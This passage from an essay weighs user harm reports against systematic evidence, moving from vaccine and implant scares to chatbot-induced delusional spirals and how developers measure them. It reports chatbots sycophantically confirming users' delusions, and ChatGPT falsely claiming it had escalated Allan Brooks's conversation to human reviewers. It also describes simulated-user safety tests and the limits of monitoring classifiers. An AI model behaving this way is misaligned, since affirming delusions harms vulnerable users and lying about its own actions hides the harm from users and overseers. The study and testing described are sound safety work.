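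Better evidence about the parents' memories comes from notes that doctors and health visitors had made years earlier. Taylor, Miller and colleagues (2002), in *Measles, mumps, and rubella vaccination and bowel problems or developmental regression*, read the records of 473 autistic children in north-east London. In 13 cases, the parents had changed their account after the publicity about MMR. They had often reported worries before the vaccine, usually before the child's first birthday, but later dated the first symptoms to after it. These cases made up under 3% of the children, though the researchers could detect a change only where the records contained both versions.

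*Recall bias, MMR, and autism* (2002) describes the same shift across a larger group. Among parents whose children had regressed, those whose children were diagnosed after the publicity were more likely to recall that the trouble began shortly after MMR than those whose children were diagnosed before it. These parents could pick up the story from the newspapers without joining a group.

Taylor and colleagues also tested Wakefield's idea that the vaccine had created a new form of autism with regression and bowel problems. If it had, both features should have become more common among autistic children after Britain introduced MMR in 1988. About 25% had regressed and 17% had bowel problems, and neither share changed significantly among children born over a 20-year period. *Lack of Association between Measles Virus Vaccine and Autism with Enteropathy* reports on 25 children with both autism and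 bowel problems. The autism had started before the vaccine in 12 and after it in 13, which is about what one would expect of two unrelated events at a similar age.

Danish researchers could avoid relying on parents' memories because everyone in Denmark has an identity number, family doctors report each vaccination to get paid, and a national register holds psychiatric diagnoses. In *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, Madsen, Hviid and colleagues (2002) linked these records for all 537,303 children born in the country from 1991 to 1998, of whom 82% had received the vaccine. After adjustment for age, sex, family background and other differences, the rate of autistic disorder in vaccinated children was 0.92 times the rate in unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). The cases did not cluster at any interval after vaccination.

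Critics objected that the vaccine might harm only a few susceptible children, too few to show up in the average. Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, therefore studied another 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 had an autism diagnosis. The ratio of autism risk in vaccinated children to that in unvaccinated children was 0.93, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.02. They found no raised risk in children with an autistic sibling, or in those with several other risk factors. The sibling result is the weakest, because only 838 children had an autistic sibling when follow-up began, and only 79 of those never had the vaccine. For children in general, the interval allows an increase of at most 2%. If the increase were that large, about 98 of every 100 vaccinated children with autism would have been autistic anyway, so nearly all the parents who blamed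 the vaccine would still be wrong.

The MMR scare did more harm than a false alarm in Woburn would have done, since that would only have led people to use some bottled water unnecessarily. In the British families covered by *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children*, MMR uptake fell from 93% in 1993–98 to 87% in 1999–2004. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* describes a steep rise in measles in 2013, which researchers attributed to adolescents who had missed the vaccine during the scare.

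### Electrosensitivity

Some people report headaches, exhaustion, poor sleep and other symptoms when they are near mobile phones, phone masts or Wi-Fi routers. Many say they react within minutes, so researchers can test the claim directly in a provocation trial, which exposes volunteers to a real signal at some times and a sham signal at others.

Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, tested 56 people who called themselves sensitive to such signals and 120 who did not. Each volunteer sat in a shielded room, five metres from an antenna behind a screen. The antenna could transmit a 2G mobile signal, a 3G signal or nothing. In the first part, everybody knew what the antenna was transmitting. The volunteers spent 15 minutes in each condition, rated their anxiety and discomfort every five minutes, and listed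 their symptoms, while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance.

The second part was double-blind. A computer set the antenna, and neither the volunteer nor the experimenter knew the setting. Volunteers had three five-minute tests on the first day. They then came back for three 50-minute tests, at least a week apart, each of a single condition. After each test they said whether they thought the signal had been on and how sure they were.

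The sensitive volunteers reported a median of five symptoms with either signal and two with none when they knew what the antenna was doing. When they did not know, they reported about three in every condition. They judged correctly whether the signal was on in 60% of the long tests, but always answering "on" would have scored 67%, because the signal was on in two tests out of three. Two of the sensitive volunteers and five of the others got all six judgements right, between 4% and 5% of each group.

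The open sessions matter because they show that the laboratory, the signal and the questionnaire could all bring out a reaction in these people. The reaction went away when participants no longer knew whether the signal was on, as expected with a nocebo effect.

In the blind tests, however, sensitive volunteers felt more agitated with the 3G signal than with none. Eltiti and colleagues noticed that nearly half of them had happened to get 3G at the first long test, when they were more agitated regardless of the signal. When the researchers compared people at the same visit, the difference was no longer significant. Cohen, Carlo and colleagues, a group of campaigners and scientists, rejected this explanation in a 2008 letter, *Sensitivity to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals*, and argued that the data showed real reactions to both signals. The explanation is plausible, but the team arrived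 at it afterwards. Only 44 sensitive people completed the blind tests, against the 132 the team had wanted, so this trial can't settle the matter on its own.

The other trials make the critics' reading unlikely. *Electrohypersensitivity* summarises a review of 40 provocation studies, which concluded that sensitive people in blind tests could not detect the fields better than chance. In *Physiological changes and symptoms associated with short-term exposure to electromagnetic fields*, researchers exposed 58 sensitive people and 92 others to imitation phone-mast signals, and nobody could identify the signals accurately.

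Some researchers reject these tests altogether. *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* argues that self-reported symptoms are too subjective for them, and that stray fields in the room may have made the sham condition no different from the real one. Stray fields would not explain why Eltiti's volunteers felt better in the open sessions when they knew the antenna was off. A stronger objection is that a short test can't detect harm from years of exposure. That is true, but the tests still count against the claim that people react within minutes, and the weaker evidence on long-term exposure has not shown a link with such symptoms either.

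Researchers in France and Belgium later asked sufferers to help design a fairer test (Bordarie, Dieudonné and colleagues, 2022, *A qualitative approach to experiential knowledge identified in focus groups*). Sufferers' associations refused to take part, partly because they doubted the researchers' independence, so the team recruited 14 individuals. Most thought a test would work only if they started it in a "neutral" state, free of the effects of earlier exposure. Some believed a good night's sleep would be enough, while others wanted several weeks away from all signals. They also disagreed about whether to use one signal or many, and one man expected to react to none of the proposed sources.

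The team eventually proposed a mixture of signals from a Wi-Fi box, a cordless phone base and a local phone mast, plus the kind of field that mains wiring produces. All but one of the participants accepted it. Their agreement was useful because people who have accepted a test beforehand will find it harder to dismiss the result. But the discussions also showed a limit of knowledge gained from experience. The participants knew how they felt but couldn't perceive the fields they blamed, so they had to infer which source was responsible, often after the event.

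The electrosensitive participants blamed the same cause for their symptoms but agreed on very little else. Bordarie and colleagues suggest that the disagreements may partly reflect the lack of medical recognition. Patients with an accepted disease learn a common vocabulary from their doctors, and a diagnosis ensures that they have broadly the same thing. That may be so, but the mothers in Lyme also had no correct diagnosis when they found that their children had the same swollen joints.

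### Silicone breast implants

During the 1980s, American women with silicone gel breast implants began to report fatigue, joint pain and connective tissue diseases such as lupus and scleroderma, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the implants because the manufacturers had not shown them to be safe. Thousands of women sued, and Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

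Chance would have produced many of these cases too. If a million women had implants and 1 in 100 women develops a connective tissue disease, 10,000 women would have both without any causal link. *Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases and Other Disorders after Breast Implantation* (Gabriel, O'Fallon and colleagues, 1994) compared 749 women in Minnesota who had implants with 1,498 who did not. Five women in the first group and ten in the second developed one of the diseases, which is the same proportion. With so few cases, the study could not exclude a risk nearly three times as high. Larger studies made an increase of that size very unlikely, and in 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that women with implants were no more likely than others to get these diseases. A 2019 analysis of the manufacturers' follow-up data reported higher rates of some of these diseases, but the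 FDA criticised its methods.

Meanwhile, doctors had found a different harm. In 1997 they described a woman with anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, next to her implant. This cancer is very rare in the breast, so a few cases were enough to raise suspicion. The FDA announced a possible link in 2011, when it knew of about 60 cases among the 5 to 10 million women worldwide with implants. *Breast Implants and the Risk of Anaplastic Large-Cell Lymphoma in the Breast* (de Boer, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2018) used Dutch records to estimate that about 1 woman in 12,000 with implants would develop it by age 70.

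The cancer occurs mainly with textured implants, whether filled with silicone gel or salt water, but the women's campaign had blamed the filling. Their evidence did not lead to the discovery of the lymphoma, and they could hardly have found it themselves, since a pathologist has to examine cells from around the implant to diagnose it. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the failed lupus lawsuits that implants were harmless, because a product can be wrongly blamed for one harm and still cause another.

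### Patients who tested their own hope

Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement and usually kills within a few years, used their own data to do much of the work of correcting testimony. Sceptics often assume that outsiders have to do this.

*Lithium delays progression of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Fornai et al., 2008) reported a trial in which 16 patients with ALS took lithium along with riluzole, the standard drug. All 16 were alive after 15 months, while about 29% of the 28 patients on riluzole alone had died. Doctors could already prescribe lithium because it treats bipolar disorder, and many patients with ALS didn't want to wait for a larger trial. Hundreds of them took lithium and recorded the results on PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients track their treatments and score their own symptoms.

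Comparing lithium users with everyone else could have been misleading. Patients whose disease was progressing slowly might have had more time and energy to seek out a new drug, which would have made lithium look effective. In *Accelerated clinical discovery using self-reported patient data collected online and a patient-matching algorithm* (2011), Wicks, Vaughan and colleagues dealt with this by matching patients on their decline before treatment. The patients had been scoring how well they could speak, walk, breathe and so on. For 149 who took lithium, the researchers used an algorithm to find 447 others on the site whose scores had followed a similar course up to the start of treatment. They compared the two groups over the next 12 months and found no effect on the disease. Randomised trials reached the same conclusion.

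The patients knew they were taking lithium, and most presumably hoped it would work. That hope should have raised their scores, so finding no benefit is more convincing than finding one would have been.

This is a good reply to the claim that self-reported data are useless, because the patients volunteered and reported their own scores. But it depends on conditions that few affected communities meet. Patients had used the same scale before anyone took the drug, and the site also held records from people who never took it. The Human Line Project has no logs from users who talked to a chatbot for just as long and came to no harm, so it could not repeat this analysis on its own files.

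### The copper coil

The side effects of the copper intrauterine device, or copper coil, a contraceptive placed in the womb, are still disputed. Doctors accept that it can make periods heavier and more painful. Members of a Swedish Facebook group also blame it for other problems, including depression, anxiety, exhaustion, hair loss and skin problems, which they attribute to excess copper or chronic inflammation. Gunnarsson and Wemrell (2022), in *On the verge between the scientific and the alternative*, report that the group started in 2014 and had grown to 8,600 members. They interviewed 23 women from the group and collected 23 essays, 11 of them by women they had also interviewed.

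Most of these women had not connected their symptoms with the coil until they found the group or a similar source, and several said they made the connection when they read other members' stories. The man in upstate New York had a similar realisation when he read about Allan Brooks, but the detail he recognised, a mission to free ChatGPT from its maker, was unusual. Fatigue, low mood and hair loss are common and have many causes, so a woman can recognise herself in a list of them whether or not copper is responsible.

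The group also urged its members to report their symptoms to the Swedish Medical Products Agency, and the number of reports prompted an investigation. The surge looks like stimulated reporting, a rise in reports that follows publicity or lawsuits without a rise in harm. But the women may equally have been reporting real harms that nobody had previously told them how to report. In 2018 the agency concluded that no scientific evidence supported their claims and that a coil was very unlikely to release enough copper to cause such symptoms.

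One of the women, who had medical training, replied that no scientific evidence showed the coil to be harmless either. She had a point, because a lack of studies is weak evidence of either safety or harm, but the agency's argument about the dose still counts against her side. Some of the women improved soon after a doctor removed the coil, but others recovered slowly or still had symptoms. Those who improved knew the coil was gone, so expectation could explain part of the change.

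Sceptics should be careful here too. In the 1970s, women in the United States formed a network that helped get an earlier coil, the Dalkon Shield, off the market. Its side effects were severe and sometimes fatal. Researchers could test the present claim by comparing new diagnoses of depression in women with copper coils and in similar women using another non-hormonal method. On the evidence so far, copper poisoning from a coil seems unlikely, but I would not class it with the MMR claim, which researchers have tested in more than a million children.

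### Telling true alarms from false ones

The most useful clue in these cases was the background rate of the illness. Four children with arthritis on one street, or a few dozen women with a lymphoma that hardly ever starts in the breast, needed an explanation. Autism, aching joints and fatigue were common enough that thousands of sincere accounts could arise by coincidence. People could have checked this at the time, and some did. According to the Open University, the editor of The Lancet asked two American vaccine experts to critique Wakefield's paper in the same issue. They pointed out that many children get the vaccine at the age when autism first becomes noticeable, and that Wakefield's clinic was already known for its interest in MMR, but newspaper readers mostly heard about the parents.

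In the true alarms, people's accounts also tended to agree on an unusual symptom. People coming off paroxetine described electric shocks in the head, and the Lyme patients remembered a spreading rash. People in the electrosensitive group blamed the same cause but described no particular pattern of illness. An investigator can check for this kind of agreement early, as long as she collects the accounts before the group's members have read one another's.

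Dates were harder to judge at first. In 1998, nobody outside the clinics could see that some parents' stories had changed, because the evidence was in confidential notes. Chat logs have an advantage here because they record what a user and a chatbot wrote on a given day, before anyone had a theory about it, though they don't record what else was happening in the user's life.

None of these clues would have been safe to rely on alone. In the summer of 2020, long Covid looked much like a false alarm because its symptoms were common, it got a great deal of publicity, and patients compared notes every day. A sceptic applying the lessons of MMR would probably have dismissed it, wrongly, as the Dutch comparison later showed. The clues are more useful for deciding what to compare and how urgently.

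How soon researchers make the comparison depends partly on how much the alarm worries officials. *Autism and measles, mumps, and rubella vaccine* (1999) appeared less than 16 months after Wakefield's paper. It examined 498 cases of autism and found no jump in cases after the vaccine was introduced and no cluster of regression in the months after vaccination. Millions of children were due to have the vaccine, and a fall in uptake would bring back measles. The complaints of the women with copper coils posed no such risk, and four years after the women formed their group, the agency told them that the evidence was lacking.

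## The view that company data and better tests are enough

Danish researchers could test the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because the state already held records on almost every child, vaccinated or not. AI developers similarly hold dated conversations with users who were harmed, users who were not, and users who never told anyone, while the Human Line hears only from people who find it.

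People who think company data are enough point out that a developer can search its logs for a failure, count how often it happens and divide by the number of users. A support group can't calculate that rate because it doesn't know how many users there are. The developer can also turn any known failure into a repeatable test. If some users have received replies telling them they are prophets, engineers can write several hundred conversations in which a user hints at being one, run them overnight on each new version, and hold back any version whose replies confirm the idea. A user's story might prompt the first such test, but the developer doesn't need the user's help after that.

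Relying on company data and better tests works only if the harm shows up in the text, somebody thinks to look for it, and the company acts on what it finds. People outside the company also have to trust its figures.

### OpenAI's estimates

To measure distress among ChatGPT's users, OpenAI wrote what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to what the signs look like and how the chatbot should and should not reply. It then looked for those signs in real conversations and produced estimates that no support group could have made. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania, and also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that the second figure amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

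OpenAI also said that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut inadequate replies, meaning those that did not fully comply with the taxonomies, by 65% to 80%. It measured the change in three ways. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October 2025.

| Type of conversation | Fall in inadequate replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Pass rate on automated test, before and after |
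|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The results for psychosis and mania are hard to reconcile. Failures on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians saw a drop of only 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the GPT-5 of August 2025. This difference makes the gap more puzzling, because OpenAI had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* that the August model gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that claim and the 65% drop since August both hold, the drop since GPT-4o should be at least 1 − 0.75 × 0.35, or about 74%.

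The most likely explanation is that the clinicians judged unusually difficult conversations. Conversations with a user deep in a spiral are also difficult, so 39% is probably the better guide to the update's effect on that user. OpenAI also used its taxonomies to train the model and to score it, which favours the model. The clinicians probably relied more on their own judgement, though any two of them agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

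The estimates of how many users are in distress have another weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. Suppose 700 of every million users are psychotic or manic, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag 630 ill users and 999 healthy ones, and a simple count would put the rate at 0.16%, more than double the true rate of 0.07%. Clinicians could measure these errors by reading samples of the conversations, but in this example they would have to check about 14,000 unflagged users to find one the detector missed. OpenAI did not give error rates, so outsiders can't correct its estimates. The reported fall is less sensitive to this problem, as long as the detector made the same mistakes before and after the update.

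A company's choice of categories also limits what it can count. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, and that it had not promised regular updates. Even within the chosen categories, it is unclear which cases count. OpenAI's guide includes isolated delusions as a milder sign, while the 0.07% figure is for possible emergencies, so someone like Allan Brooks could be counted or left out.

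Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who adds that AI companies tend to publish findings that suggest they have the problem under control. Outsiders can at least test the product. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist in Britain posed as patients and found that the free version of ChatGPT-5 still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice. Two testers can't check a claimed fall of 65%, because a model can improve a great deal and still fail in ways a clinician quickly notices.

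### Clio and the problems nobody has named

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to look for problems that nobody has yet categorized (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first extracts facts about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Clio converts these facts into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar numbers for similar conversations, and a standard algorithm uses the numbers to sort the conversations into groups. A model then writes a title and summary for each group based on samples from it. Clio arranges thousands of these groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse without reading anybody's chats.

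The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not a good reason to skip this kind of analysis.

Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers, which are programs that flag conversations for breaking the rules. The classifiers had flagged harmless combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and they had caught only 31% of the conversations in a worrying group of role-plays with sensitive themes. A company that relied on its classifiers alone would not have known about either problem.

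A spiral would be harder to find this way. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for rare behaviour, however serious. To protect privacy, it normally discards groups with too few accounts, although Anthropic's safety staff can switch that limit off. The grouping also depends on what the analysts ask about each conversation. If they ask only for the topic, Clio might well file three weeks of excited talk about a new theory of numbers under mathematics. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and has no data on what users do after the chat.

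Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues later used Clio to study a harm they had defined beforehand. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest for "reality distortion potential" on a four-step scale from none to severe. A conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information.

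Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* found severe distortion in about 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. In one group of these, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Claude endorsed what users already believed more often than it invented something new, and in most groups the beliefs grew as the conversation went on. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe distortion more often than to others.

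The study by Sharma and colleagues is the best evidence for trusting company data. In conversations that no support group had selected, they found the pattern that Human Line members describe. But they cite published reports of users with delusions, so they knew what to look for, and the study doesn't show that Anthropic would have found spirals without such reports.

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a week, however ChatGPT responded. Anthropic counted conversations, of which one user can have dozens in a week, and included those in which the chatbot behaved badly, whether or not the user was ill.

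Sharma and colleagues also report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. A model that always output "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe", so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how well the model rates the severe cases, which matter most here.

To estimate actual harm, the team looked for signs in the chat that a user had taken on a distorted belief and acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true figure is probably higher, because someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so. They also analysed each transcript on its own, so they could not follow one person over several weeks.

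### Models that play vulnerable users

Logs can reveal a failure only after somebody has experienced it. To find failures earlier, researchers have one AI model play a vulnerable user and another grade the replies of the model being tested. These tests are cheap. In *AI induced psychosis*, a researcher ran 12-message conversations between a simulated psychotic user and eleven models for about $100. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) presents a public benchmark of 16 such cases, each 12 exchanges long, with separate scores for confirming the user's delusion, helping them do harm and steering them towards help.

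Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built a much larger test from 18 reported cases of serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, they recorded what the chatbot had done and what followed. They then had GPT-5 write five new versions of each case for each of 24 kinds of user, who differed in age, sex and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. One of the original cases involved a 35-year-old man in Florida who believed that OpenAI had killed Juliette, a sentient being inside ChatGPT. Police shot him dead after he charged at them with a knife. In one new version, a 16-year-old girl has the same belief and shoves her father when he tries to take her phone.

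GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages, which grew more disturbed in stages taken from clinical research. The researchers gave the messages one at a time, along with the earlier conversation, to four models. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, rated whether each reply made harm more or less likely. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 86.7% of its replies rated as making harm less likely. The figure was 57.2% for Google's Gemma 3, 43.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and 25.8% for Euryale, a model popular for companionship and role-play.

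GPT-5 made matters worse in 20.8% of its replies at the first stage of distress and 6.9% at the fourth. Distress is easier to recognise when a user announces a plan to die than when she starts calling a chatbot her secret best friend. But a good reply might help more at the earlier stage, because she still has friends and a job and can change her mind more easily. A developer could hardly learn about these early failures from complaints, because few people complain at that stage.

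The design is poorly suited to studying spirals because the researchers wrote the user's messages in advance, so the simulated user becomes equally disturbed whether the chatbot challenges or encourages him. Their test can show that a chatbot goes along with a delusion, but not that it deepens one or that a better reply would have brought the user back to reality. The grader received a description of the scenario and a single exchange, without the earlier conversation. It also came from the same family as GPT-5, which scored highest, and may have favoured replies in a style like its own.

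The researchers tested the models without the standing instructions that companies usually add to their products. This matters because a good result through the API that programmers use is weak evidence about the ChatGPT interface that the public uses, and vice versa. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two, and according to its abstract, researchers almost never test the public interface.

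More recently, researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes 30 invented people aged 17 to 68, based on real cases, each with a delusion and a history, such as isolation, that might make them vulnerable. A model writes their messages during the conversation. In *SimAI* (2026), the simulated user's psychological state also changes during the conversation. Researchers have asked clinicians to check some of these methods, as in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026).

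The papers disagree about how far to trust results from simulated users. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) argues that simulated trials should be the main way to evaluate mental health AI, partly because clinicians endorsed how its artificial patients thought and fared. *SimAI* is more cautious. It presents its findings as facts about simulated users and says researchers should still check them against expert role-play and, where ethical, real conversations. The cautious position seems right, because clinicians can judge whether an artificial patient is believable but not whether real users behave that way with a chatbot.

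Simulated conversations are also short. Those in the study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues averaged about 18 exchanges, whereas Brooks's ran to more than a million words. In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) it announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

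Archiwaranguprok and colleagues complain that companies make their products safer only after documented harm, citing Character.AI, which added suicide-prevention features after a lawsuit. But their test began with 18 documented cases, which they could use only because a victim, a relative or a reporter had made them public. Simulation can test for a known failure across other users and circumstances, and may find variants that nobody has reported, but in these studies it still depended on people to describe the failure first.

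### The transcripts of Allan Brooks

In Brooks's case, the company already had the data. Steven Adler, the researcher Raicu quotes, worked at OpenAI for four years. With Brooks's permission, he read all the transcripts and described them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

Brooks broke free with some help from Google's Gemini, then tried to report what had happened so that OpenAI could protect other users. He told ChatGPT that the company needed to know immediately, and it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had raised another one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

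ChatGPT had made this up. It could not send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether OpenAI's systems had flagged anything. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the messages were so convincing that Adler wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not. Most users have nobody to ask, and some who got similar promises presumably thought they had reported the problem and went no further. If so, OpenAI's record of complaints would be missing the people whom the chatbot had misled.

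Brooks went further and wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said that it had affected him severely and offered the full transcripts. ChatGPT, he said, had told him the world's fate was in his hands and had urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. After an automated exchange, support told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage what it remembered. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the trust and safety team or the lawyers. Support replied that chatbots sometimes get things wrong and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again, attaching files of excerpts, and Adler found no sign that anyone who could change the product had read them.

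Adler then ran the logs through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly earlier in 2025. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. Without the same figures for ordinary conversations, we can't tell how well the classifiers would distinguish Brooks from millions of users who merely got a lot of praise. Still, rates that high over a million words should have prompted someone to review the conversation. Adler told Nolan that the signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

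Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. This is much of the reason they did not see how common the disturbing conversations were. Adler had made a similar point about testing in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, writing that OpenAI had not run the right tests for sycophancy before its April 2025 update.

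Better data would not necessarily have led to action. The same article describes a study of heavy users that OpenAI ran with researchers at MIT. The study's troubling results appeared online in March 2025, two months before Brooks's crisis, and OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company set the idea aside until reports of severe harm emerged months later. Staffing also limits how companies respond. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages that reach them.

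OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress, including by encouraging breaks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. These address a real gap, because a request that looks harmless today may look different beside what the user said last week. OpenAI said that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%. It also did not update its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

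The May 2026 changes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Brooks thought he was saving the world. He threatened nobody and was not planning to hurt himself, so a system that monitors for violence might have recorded nothing about him.

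## The view that reports must be collected and counted systematically

When Allan Brooks offered OpenAI his transcripts, its support team told him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. People who want systematic reporting would say that the company had no way to use the transcripts. One man's complaint can't show whether his case is unusual. If fifty people had described the same thing on the same form in the same month, someone could have worked out which version of ChatGPT they had been using and considered withdrawing it.

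Proponents of this view accept much of what the other camps say, but they think an analyst can correct for some of the self-selection in harm reports if she knows who used the product and can set an upper bound on how unevenly people report. Vaccine regulators already partly do this. It is much less clear that anyone could do it for chatbots today.

### What a reporting scheme needs

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, set out the proposal in most detail. Aggregated individual reporting is a system that collects reports about one product, analyses them together and ties the results to action. It has three parts:

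- People affected by the product report specific experiences with it.
- An administrator combines the reports as they arrive, to learn how the product behaves.
- Certain results lead the administrator to act, for example by withdrawing a version or opening an investigation.

A reporting scheme has to cover a particular product, because nobody can fix "AI" in general. It can accept reports from relatives as well as users. This matters for delusional spirals, because a user who believes a chatbot's claim that he is saving the world has little reason to report the chatbot.

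Much depends on who runs the reporting scheme. A developer knows when each update went out and can reverse it within days, but it can also define the problem narrowly or keep quiet about the results. A business customer has less control. A hospital, for example, can't rewrite the software it buys for writing up doctors' appointments, but it can collect its doctors' complaints, press the supplier and tell staff when to avoid the tool. An outside body, such as a government agency or a charity, is more independent, but it sees only what people send in and needs publicity or the law to get anything changed.

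Outside bodies also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension for checking couriers' pay, which was widely praised but no longer exists. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had more success with a 2020–21 project in which volunteers recorded YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

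### Incident databases and flaw reports

The best-known public lists of AI harms are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, and an OECD monitor that gathers news stories automatically. Their entries are mostly news events, such as the New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) discusses several records about chatbots and vulnerable users. Two concern the death of a 16-year-old and the lawsuit against OpenAI that followed, and another concerns a study in which researchers posed as troubled adolescents. All of them belong in such a database, but their total would not mean much.

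Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how misleading incident counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, so recorded harm grew at least five-thousandfold. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the rise, and one of them recorded an estimate that OpenAI itself had published of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

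Even a more systematic count of reports depends on how many people use the product, how often it harms them and how readily they report it. If the number of users doubles and a lawsuit makes people twice as likely to report harm, the count quadruples even though the product is no more dangerous.

Flaw disclosure comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program tells the maker, who repairs it, and the two agree on when to publish. Longpre and colleagues worked out a version for AI in 2025, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a flaw reporting system that also draws on that tradition. This approach suits a fault that an engineer can reproduce from one report, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. It suits spirals less well, because a single reply that calls a user's idea "revolutionary" may be harmless, and an engineer who receives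 one could reasonably close the case. She might think differently if she knew that 200 other people had sent in similar replies and that 40 of them had later lost their jobs. Dai and colleagues would keep most of the flaw disclosure process and add the counting and the commitment to act.

Anthropic's Clio combines data about one product by sorting conversations into groups. But it starts from all conversations, whereas a report contains somebody's judgement that something went wrong and often describes what happened after the chat ended.

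### Bank complaints and vaccine reports

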